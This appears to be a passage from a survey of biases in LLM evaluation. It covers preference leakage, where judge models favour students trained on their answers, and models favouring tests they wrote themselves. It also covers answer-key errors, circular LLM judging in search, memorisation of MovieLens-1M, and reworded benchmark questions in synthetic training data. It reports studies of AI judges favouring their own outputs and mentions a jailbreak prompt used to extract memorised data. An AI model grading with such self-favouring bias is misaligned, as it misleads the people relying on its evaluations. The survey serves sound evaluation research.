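An LLM judge usually grades free-form answers, and its verdicts can be skewed even when the test items contain no clue. Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the generator). If the generator or one of its relatives later judges the student, the student may score well because its answers sound like the generator's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name. It differs from contamination because the student need not have seen any test question, even a reworded one.

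### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. On each teacher's answers, they trained one copy of each of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction training so that the students had not already learned from other models' answers. They then compared copies of the same student in pairs on two standard sets of questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using each teacher as a judge. All these models are several generations old by December 2026.

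On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two judges disagreed about which of these Mistral students was better.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins (%) | Gemini's student wins (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8 | 63.2 |

For students i and j, let "own" be the win rate a student gets from its own teacher and "avg" the mean of its win rates from the two judges:

leakage score = ½ × [(ownᵢ − avgᵢ) / avgᵢ + (ownⱼ − avgⱼ) / avgⱼ]

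GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95 percent across the two judges. Its teacher gives it 9.15 points more than that, which is 19.9 percent of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05 percent, and its teacher also gives it 9.15 points more, which is 16.9 percent of its average. The leakage score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4 percent. When two students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student. In this case the gap is about 18 points.

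A positive score can't show which judge is responsible, since one may be neutral and the other heavily biased. Three people compared the answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The leakage scores also depend heavily on which two models are the teachers. Averaged over both question sets, the Mistral students' score was 23.6 percent with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern.

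Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the generator, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Generator learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 2.8 |

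In the two cases of inheritance, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers used to train another Mistral model, and the original teacher judged the result. Most of the preference remained. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original judges in the same-series comparison, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro replaced them in the older-series comparison. Those older models are weaker judges, and inconsistent verdicts push win rates towards 50 percent, so the low score of 2.8 may partly reflect poor judging.

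Leakage also depended on the training method. Students that learned from a generator's choices between two answers, instead of from answers the generator wrote, had a leakage score of 5.2 percent. When the researchers mixed the generator's answers with human-written ones, leakage rose with the generator's share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

### What the student picks up

The students' answers carry a recognisable trace of the teacher. A small classifier trained on labelled answers identified which of three students had written a new answer 82.4 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. The judges mostly did no better than chance at recognising their own students. The judges had only a prompt, while the classifier had training examples, but the result suggests that a judge can favour its student without being able to identify it.

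To find out what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge in this experiment.

| Leakage score (%) | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Without the style | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Without the format | 9.8 | 14.5 |
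| Without the wording | 11.2 | 18.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that style and format matter most and wording matters little. The claim about wording fits the second pair but not the first, where changing the wording removed more than a third of the leakage. The experiment also lacks a neutral rewrite for comparison. Qwen3-8B's own writing patterns would make the two students' answers more alike whatever its instructions were, which could lower the score without showing which feature caused the leakage.

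A separate test of remedies adds to this doubt. Using human-labelled comparisons, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured the model under study than its rival. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Warning the judge did not help either. The best remedy cut the difference to 7.3 points by using a separate set of labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's bias in similar cases and correct for it.

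### Tests that a model writes itself

Self-favouring can also come from the questions. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each text scored every translation of it. The researchers converted the scores into ranks and averaged them.

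| Average rank (1 is best) | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. The measure of self-favouring is

self-favouring = rank on own test − average rank on the other models' tests

For Claude, this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. A negative number means that the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. To separate the two sources, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues also scored the models' texts with an independent translation metric and had the models judge translations of human-written texts.

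| Self-favouring | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The researchers conclude that the two sources of self-favouring compound, because writing and judging together produced more of it than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced more than the two together. Only Claude's results fit the idea that the effects add up. The comparison is rough because the judging test used different texts, but the table is better evidence that each source exists than that they reinforce each other.

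A model's tendency to repeat itself could give it an advantage on texts it wrote. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts repeated phrases over and over. One repeated a single Aymara word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it as a normal sentence about mobile phones. This advantage was usually small, since Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 81 to 90 percent of such texts, compared with 94 to 95 percent for Claude's.

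To select more varied texts, the researchers measured how much each one resembled the same model's other texts:

similarity of a text = average of its five highest chrF scores against the model's other texts

The chrF score measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. The researchers kept the 50 least similar texts out of each 200 and compared them with 50 chosen at random.

| Self-favouring | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
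| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes only, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writes only, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writes and judges, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and judges, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The effect looks larger in the paper's main comparison, which compares the most varied texts with the most repetitive ones. The comparison with random texts matters more to someone deciding whether to filter. In that comparison, filtering helped somewhat when the model only wrote the texts. When the model also judged, only Gemini's self-favouring fell noticeably.

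The models favoured themselves much less when they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara; the effect was no more than 0.15 places. On open-ended chat questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude hardly favoured themselves, but GPT-4.1 still did, by about 0.2 places, as much as in Bemba.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Translation has no single right answer, but many tests do, and then a model can favour itself without acting as a judge. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write questions and answer keys, then take one another's tests. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

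self-bias = relative accuracy on own test − relative accuracy on a human-made test

Average self-bias was 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on exam-style questions. Yuan and colleagues measured three possible causes separately. They tested the effect of language style by having a model paraphrase human-written questions. They tested the effect of subject choice by having o3-mini, standing in for a person, reword and answer the model's own questions. They tested the effect of errors in the answer key by having the model write the key for human-written questions.

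| Cause of self-bias | Mathematics | Exam-style questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

A model that puts a wrong answer in the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. This accounts for 67 percent of the combined effects in mathematics and 80 percent on the exam-style questions. The three effects add up to more than the self-bias they are meant to explain, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They don't contradict the translation study, which had no answer key and tested models in languages they were weak in.

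SILENCER, the proposed remedy, gives the generators a shared list of subjects, has them paraphrase one another's questions, and shows each the others' answers so that it can correct its answer key. It then combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results. On mathematics, the first three steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 0.014. The correlation with results on the human-made test rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

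Dilution explains most of this. If a model gains 0.100 on its own questions and nothing on other models' questions, mixing tests from three models should leave a self-bias of about 0.033, and mixing seven should leave 0.014. Yuan and colleagues found 0.031 and 0.008 when they mixed the tests equally. Correcting the answer keys improved them less, raising the estimated share of right answers only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent. Mixing therefore spreads the remaining errors across models instead of removing them.

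### Search results and circular evaluation

In search, an LLM ranker orders documents by their relevance to a query, and an LLM judge decides whether each document is relevant, so the two do nearly the same job. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether LLM judges favour LLM rankers. For comparison, they built an ideal ranking from human relevance labels, then made worse versions by swapping top results with bottom ones. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for queries from 2019. Scores are higher when the most relevant results come first.

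| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal ranking from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal ranking, first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ranking by RankT5, a small trained model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The LLM judge reversed the order of the ideal rankings and the LLM rankings, which Balog and colleagues take as clear evidence of bias towards LLM rankers. But the judge also raised the score of keyword search, the only ordinary system without an LLM, by 0.206. That was slightly more than it raised either LLM ranker's score, so the LLM rankers gained no advantage over keyword search. The ideal rankings scored below the LLM rankings because they follow human labels, which the judge often disagreed with.

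Human scoring is also circular here, because the same labels were used to produce the ideal ranking and to grade it. If some labels were wrong, the LLM ranker and judge might both have been right to disagree with them. New human judgements of the disputed documents would settle this. In a separate test, the judge didn't prefer documents that Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten, so any preference the ranker and judge share seems to be about which documents are relevant, not who wrote them.

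Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, provide stronger evidence of circular evaluation. They reordered the results of 60 search systems using grades from Umbrela, an LLM-based relevance judge. Scores based on human labels improved, so Umbrela was useful as part of a search system. But when Umbrela also evaluated the reordered results, 12 systems scored above 0.95, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

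Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about which system was better in 8 percent of pairs before the reordering and 18 percent after it. This is an extreme case because the same grades determined both the order and the score, so a score close to 1 was almost automatic. A system that used a different LLM to reorder its results might gain less.

### Is the favoured model simply better?

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be right, because a strong model can be both a good judge and a good writer. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own mental-health conversations 4.84 out of 5 and those of GPT-5.2, the next best, 3.39. Three of the four other judges also put Claude first, but by no more than 0.77 points. Claude's lead therefore seems real, though its own scores make the lead look larger. On general questions, by contrast, Qwen 2.5 7B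 ranked itself joint first, while the other four judges all ranked it last.

The preference leakage experiment rules out the simplest version of this explanation, because both judges compare the same pair of answers. If GPT-4o's student were better by both judges' standards, its win rate would rise with both judges without widening the gap between the two rates. The judges may still favour different but legitimate qualities, such as brevity and detail, and pass these preferences on to their students. In that case the leakage score would measure a difference in the judges' preferences, and a ranking would still depend on which model is the judge.

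*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar control to much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Even models whose answers ranked among the weakest did this, so superior quality can't explain it.

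Comparing a model with its peers exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the peers also push their own answers up. In a strict ranking of n models, if each moves itself up by d places, every other model falls by d/(n − 1) on average. The measured difference is then

d + d/(n − 1) = d × n/(n − 1)

With eight models, a measured shift of 1.22 positions corresponds to an actual shift, d, of about 1.07, so the correction is minor. With three models, as in the translation study, the measured shift would be 1.5 times the actual shift.

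Outside standards of quality avoid this problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a separate estimate of that answer's quality. SILENCER's comparison with a human-made test serves a similar purpose, but some models had probably seen such tests in training, which would make their self-bias look smaller.

Even when a question has a known right answer, a judge that favors its own wrong answer may be mistaken rather than biased. A model that got a hard question wrong may also miss the mistake when judging, no matter which model made it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Some judges may show no self-preference on this stricter test. *UDA* (2025)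 found that some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

### What an unrelated generator changes

BiasRecBench uses a generator that is not under test, which avoids the most direct forms of self-favouring. No tested model gets credit for repeating a mistake it put in the answer key or takes a test full of its own phrases. But any wrong answers in the key still favour models that make the same mistakes as the generator, and those models may well be related to it.

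It is also hard to tell which models are unrelated, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and a model from one company may have learned from another company's model. The inheritance results suggest that learning from another model can matter more than sharing a brand with it, with leakage scores of 19.3 and 22.3 percent compared with 8.9 percent for models of the same series. But model family still matters. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges of text about images and found that the judge favored the related model in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

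Changing who writes the questions does not correct a biased judge. In the preference leakage experiment, the test questions came from established benchmarks, and the judges still favoured their students. Dietz and colleagues suggest having several LLMs vote on each answer and leaving out any that are related to the system under test. Rotating the judges is cheaper. Zhu and colleagues found that, on general questions, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51 percent of the time, and that rotating five judges reduced this to 20 percent with the same number of judgements. Neither method removes a preference that all the judges share.

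An unrelated generator doesn't prevent shortcuts in the items either, such as BiasRecBench's placing of every endorsement on a wrong option.

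## Recommendation datasets that models have memorised

Using an unrelated generator does not help if the test data were public before the model was trained, because the model may have memorised them. This is a particular risk for LLM recommenders in the older sense, which predict a user's choices from past behaviour. Researchers test them on public records of what people chose, so the answers are in the same files as the histories.

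### Hiding what users chose next

In a typical test, researchers sort each user's choices by date, hide the last one and ask the system to predict it from the rest. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also sets aside the second-to-last choice for tuning. Other researchers hide a fifth of each user's choices. The system often has to search a whole catalogue, whereas in BiasRecBench a model picks from a short list with a planted claim.

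MovieLens-1M, one of the most widely used recommendation datasets, contains about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. The film file lists each film's number, title and genres, and the user file lists each user's number, gender, age, occupation and ZIP code. The ratings file has one line per rating, with the user's number, the film's number, the rating and the time. A model that has memorised the ratings file can continue a user's history by recalling the next lines, without inferring what the user likes. Memorising the film file gives no such advantage, because that file doesn't record who rated what.

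A high score on MovieLens can mislead even if the system has memorised nothing. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* that the website's own recommender strongly influenced which films people rated. In the ratings they studied, from 2015 to 2018, 49 percent of users entered all their ratings in a single day, because they were recording films they had already watched. A system can therefore do well by learning the order in which the website presents films. Fan and colleagues consider this the main reason recommenders that model the order of choices succeed on MovieLens. MovieLens-1M is older than these ratings, but the website was already choosing films by predicted rating before 2015.

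### Reciting MovieLens-1M

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested whether nine models could reproduce MovieLens-1M. They told each model to act as the dataset, showed it a few example lines and gave it the start of another. The model had to return a film's exact title from the film's number, a user's full profile from the user's number, and the next film in a user's ratings from the user's number and current film.

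They then tested the same models as recommenders. Each model received a user's number and the titles in 80 percent of that user's history, and had to recommend 50 films. The last column shows how often its first recommendation was among the hidden 20 percent.

| Percent | Films recalled | Users recalled | User's films recalled | First recommendation right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 16.5 | 9.4 | 28.0 |
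| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.5 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

All nine models are several generations old as of December 2026. The results for films are good evidence that GPT-4o was trained on the film file or a copy of it, because general knowledge of cinema doesn't include the number a dataset assigns to each film. GPT-4o recalled 89.1 percent of the most popular fifth of films and 64.0 percent of the least popular fifth.

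The other two recall rates are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often a guess would be right. An average user rated about 166 of the 3,883 films. If any film the user had rated counted as a match, a random film would match 4.3 percent of the time, and a popular one more often. If only the very next film counted, guesses would match far less often. The user rates hardly depend on model size. Llama 3.1 405B recalled nearly eight times as many films as Llama 3.2 1B, but only 1.4 times as many users.

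Di Palma and colleagues conclude that models that memorise more also recommend better. GPT-4o's first recommendation was right 28.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for the best conventional recommender they tested. But the link is weakest for recalled choices, the kind of memory that would reveal the answers. Across the nine models, the rank correlation with recommendation accuracy is 0.45 for recalled choices and 0.77 for recalled films, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Llama 3.3 70B recalled less than Llama 3.1 405B on all three measures of memorisation but recommended better.

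Larger models also tend to have learned more about films in general, which could explain both their recall and their recommendations. A control could repeat the recommendation test with the same history but another user's number. If accuracy fell, the model would have been using the number to retrieve memorised data about the user, but if it didn't, the model might still have retrieved that data from the history itself.

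### What the detection methods missed

Researchers from the same group later compared three other ways of finding memorised data in small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*).

The first was a jailbreak prompt, which tries to get around a model's restrictions. It rarely recovered a correct line. Most answers were invented titles or random numbers, and the results were too poor for the researchers to measure in detail.

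In the second study, Colacicco and colleagues looked for memorised data in the model's activations. They wrote true statements, such as that *Toy Story* is in MovieLens-1M, and false ones about invented films, such as "Storymanji". Then, without using the true/false labels, they searched for a pattern in the activations that separated the two groups. The two versions of this method were right 92 and 94 percent of the time for films, but only 51 to 53 percent for users and ratings, where guessing gives 50 percent.

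The model may score highly on films only because it can tell real titles from invented ones. Colacicco and colleagues acknowledge this. Using real films that are not in MovieLens-1M as the false examples would test this explanation.

In the third method, an LLM wrote 100 prompts, the researchers tested them on part of the dataset, and the LLM then improved the best ones. This recovered up to 18.1 percent of films from the smaller model and 26 percent from the larger one, compared with 1.9 and 2.7 percent in the 2025 study. Testing with a single handwritten prompt can therefore greatly underestimate how much a model has memorised.

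For users and ratings, however, the automatic prompts recovered less than 0.1 percent, whereas the 2025 study reported 11 to 13 percent of users and over 6 percent of ratings for models of the same sizes. Colacicco and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on such data because they split long numbers into pieces with little meaning. But that can't explain why the earlier prompt recovered so much more of the same kind of data. Until this contradiction is resolved, the evidence that these small models memorised users' choices is weak.

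### Leaking the data on purpose

Recall tests can't show how much memorisation would inflate a recommender's score. To measure this, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, deliberately trained a model on test data:

1. They took 10 percent of MovieLens-1M or of a dataset of Amazon book purchases, including some of the test items.
2. They added equally large samples from six other datasets, covering subjects such as music, news and sports products.
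3. They trained Vicuna-7B, an old open model, on this mixture. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters.
4. They built the same recommenders on the original model and on the contaminated one, and compared their scores.

The main score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the recommender ranks a film the user liked above one the user didn't. The table shows three of the seven recommenders on MovieLens-1M. TALLRec relies on the language model alone, while the other two also use patterns in many users' choices.

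| AUC on MovieLens-1M | No leak | MovieLens data only | Other datasets only | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TALLRec | 0.704 | 0.880 | 0.523 | 0.622 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.635 | 0.769 |
| BinLLM | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.623 | 0.782 |

All three scores rose with data from MovieLens and fell with data from elsewhere. The mixture had inconsistent effects, raising scores in six of 14 comparisons across both test datasets and lowering them in eight. BinLLM, for example, gained 6.0 percent on MovieLens-1M but lost 9.1 percent on Amazon books.

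Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains came from memory or from a better model of users' tastes by splitting the test set into user–item pairs that had leaked and pairs that had not. On MovieLens-1M, BinLLM's AUC, calculated for each user and then averaged, rose from 0.690 to 0.878 on leaked pairs but only from 0.692 to 0.719 on the rest. On Amazon books, it rose from 0.630 to 0.744 on leaked pairs and from 0.625 to 0.640 on the rest. If the extra training had mainly taught the model what people like, the two groups should have improved by similar amounts.

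The losses from unrelated data seem to come mostly from its format. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on several datasets separately. Epinions, a collection of product reviews presented as lists of past choices, like MovieLens, left the scores almost unchanged. Last.fm, presented as lists of interests, and Amazon sports products, presented as lists of product features, lowered them substantially. This suggests that an unrelated subject is not enough to lower the scores, and that they may have dropped because the model became used to a different kind of input. With so few datasets, though, other differences between them could also be responsible.

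The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. A 10 percent sample should contain about a tenth of the test pairs. Combining the leaked and unleaked results in that proportion gives BinLLM a user average of roughly 0.735 on MovieLens-1M, but the reported figure from the experiment with MovieLens data alone is 0.792. The researchers drew new samples for that experiment, but resampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap. BinLLM also has the same two scores, to four decimal places, under two different mixtures that were supposed to be independent samples.

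Zhang and colleagues argue that their results are a lower limit on the harm, since training all of a model's parameters would let it memorise more. This is true if the training data stay the same, but in ordinary training a recommendation dataset is a tiny part of the text and doesn't come last. The mixture also had only small effects on the largest model tested. With Llama 3.1 70B, BinLLM lost 1.4 percent on MovieLens-1M and gained 1.5 percent on Amazon books. These changes could easily depend on which items were in the sample.

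### Knowing films and remembering answers

Memorisation is hard to recognise in a single answer. In one example from the simulation, a user had watched the first two *Star Wars* films, and the hidden choice was the third, *Return of the Jedi*. The original model recommended *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and the contaminated one recommended *Return of the Jedi*. Zhang and colleagues present this as memorisation, but anyone who knows the series could give the same answer without seeing the dataset.

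Comparing leaked and unleaked pairs separates the two explanations much better, because general knowledge of films should help with both groups. Another approach uses requests that people wrote after the model's training data ended. *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using Reddit posts in which people describe the kind of film they want. The model could not have memorised replies to the newer posts, but its training data still covered most of the films in them.

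The F1 score combines the share of the model's ten recommendations that were right with the share of the right films it found. It was 0.196 on the older posts and 0.167 on the newer ones. The paper calls this decline not significant because the margins of error overlap slightly. But if those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Some of the newer posts may have called for films released after the model's training, which would lower the score even if the model had not memorised the older replies. Either way, the model kept 85 percent of its score, so most of its success came from its knowledge of films and its ability to interpret requests.

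### Memorisation during fine-tuning

A recommender can also memorise patterns from data it is meant to learn from, without having seen the test answers. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen-3.5-4B, a much newer model. They fine-tuned it on Amazon purchases of sports, toy and beauty products, leaving out each user's last purchase.

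If many customers bought a football shirt straight after a football, the model may recommend the shirt to anyone who has bought the ball. Kim and colleagues call this one-hop memorisation. For each user, they collected the items that had directly followed any of the user's purchases in the training data and kept the 50 most frequent:

one-hop share = (top five recommendations that are among these items) / 5

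The average share was higher for the LLM than for TIGER, a recommender that doesn't start from a pretrained language model. The LLM's recommendations were also more accurate, but in five of six comparisons its relative advantage was larger for users whose hidden purchase was among the 50 items.

Starting from a pretrained model seems to matter more than size. The same LLM design with random starting values had a share close to TIGER's, while making either system larger had no consistent effect. On toys, however, SASRec, an older recommender that identifies items only by number, had a higher share than the LLM.

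This kind of memorisation doesn't invalidate a test, because the system learned the pattern from data it was allowed to use. The measure can't distinguish recalling a particular customer's purchases from learning that people often buy two things in succession. The main drawback of this memorisation is that it helps little when a user's next purchase doesn't follow a familiar sequence.

Kim and colleagues therefore also trained the model to name items that people often buy within a few purchases of each other, and items with similar descriptions. This raised by an average of 21 percent the share of users whose hidden purchase was in the top five. Across datasets and ways of labelling items, the accuracy gain averaged 40 percent for users whose purchase was not among the 50 common successors and 16 percent for the others. On toys, the share of hidden purchases in the top five rose from 6.3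 to 7.8 percent. When the researchers replaced the related items with random ones, it fell to 5.4 percent, so the improvement came from the relations between items, not just from more training.

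## Reworded test questions in synthetic training data

A model can recite MovieLens-1M only if its training data included the file or a copy of it, but test questions can also get into training data in different words. Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, and this text can pass on test content as well as the other model's style. If the other model has seen a test and is asked for practice problems, it may paraphrase a test question without anyone intending to copy the test. It can also write an equivalent question by chance, because simple exercises of a given type can't vary much.

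### Why word matching misses a paraphrase

Suppose a test includes this question: "A kettle holds 1.7 litres and a cup holds 250 millilitres. How many full cups can you pour from a full kettle?" A generated exercise reads: "An urn contains 1,700 ml of tea. Each mug takes a quarter of a litre. What is the largest number of mugs that staff can fill to the brim?"

Both questions require dividing 1,700 by 250 and rounding down to six. But the two texts don't share two consecutive words, and the usual filters look for much longer matches. GPT-3's developers searched for runs of 13 shared words, and GPT-4's developers searched for runs of 50 shared characters. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that solution fragments and discussions of a question can also get past such filters.

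Searches that also accept similar words find some reworded questions that exact matching misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool for such searches, lists 36 benchmark questions that only its flexible search flagged. A manual check confirmed that several had reworded equivalents in the training text.

### Searching open training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such equivalents semantic duplicates. A training item counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever its wording. They looked for duplicates in the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they trained it on. The search covered all the fine-tuning data and a 1 percent sample of the much larger body of text used before that:

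1. An embedding model turned each test item and training text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning.
2. The researchers compared the lists u and v of each pair by their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.
3. From the closest 0.1 percent of matches, they took 100 candidates per test item in each of five training datasets.
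4. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged.

They found at least one duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 75.9 percent of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They also reproduced several developers' published filters, which together caught only 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP ones.

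Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the first judge missed up to 30 percent of certain duplicates and the search didn't cover all the data. But false positives could also inflate the figures, because a test item counts as having a duplicate if the judges accept just one of its 100 candidates. If they wrongly accepted 1 percent of candidates, independently of each other, 63 percent of test items would appear to have a duplicate. This doesn't undermine the MBPP result, since about 40 percent of the close matches were duplicates. The CodeForces result is less secure, because only 28.4 percent of those problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

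The search also found that filtering had failed to remove at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, which appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half the items in a benchmark, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from that half (seen) and the other half (unseen). They also tested it on a control benchmark from a related field to check whether any improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

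| Accuracy (%) | Before | Seen items | Unseen items | Control benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
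| MBPP, reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The MuSR items in this experiment were murder mysteries, one of the benchmark's three kinds of task. An LLM wrote them from trees of facts. The reworded versions kept the murderer but changed the story and the facts about the innocent suspect. Accuracy rose as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, so the model can't simply have remembered answers. It had learned something about how this benchmark's mysteries work, much as models learned from VSI-Bench's templates. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning an improvement that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones.

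The MuSR result supports the first half of that description better than the second. On the control, another set of detective stories, Olmo 3 scored close to the 24 percent expected from guessing, so the control may have been too hard to show any improvement. The best-matched control is HumanEval, a second set of Python tasks. Its score rose by 11.7 points after training on reworded MBPP tasks, which looks like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded questions hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by about nine points.

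The researchers also trained on the non-duplicate texts most similar to each benchmark and saw little or no improvement. They conclude that a similar topic isn't enough to improve performance. This is a weak comparison for MuSR because the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled its mysteries, so it doesn't show how training on other murder mysteries would affect performance.

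A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. If 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of matches are duplicates, each MBPP task has about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained on clean data getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

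Calling the duplication rate "realistic" is generous. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR questions in the data they searched, and the rate comes from MBPP, a test of elementary programming. It seems high even for MBPP, which has 257 test tasks. If each task had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, about a tenth of all training examples would be duplicates, unless many of them duplicated several tasks at once. The experiment does show that a model's score can rise even if it hasn't seen exact copies of the test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues say their results mean that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but not illusory.

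### A detector for reworded contamination

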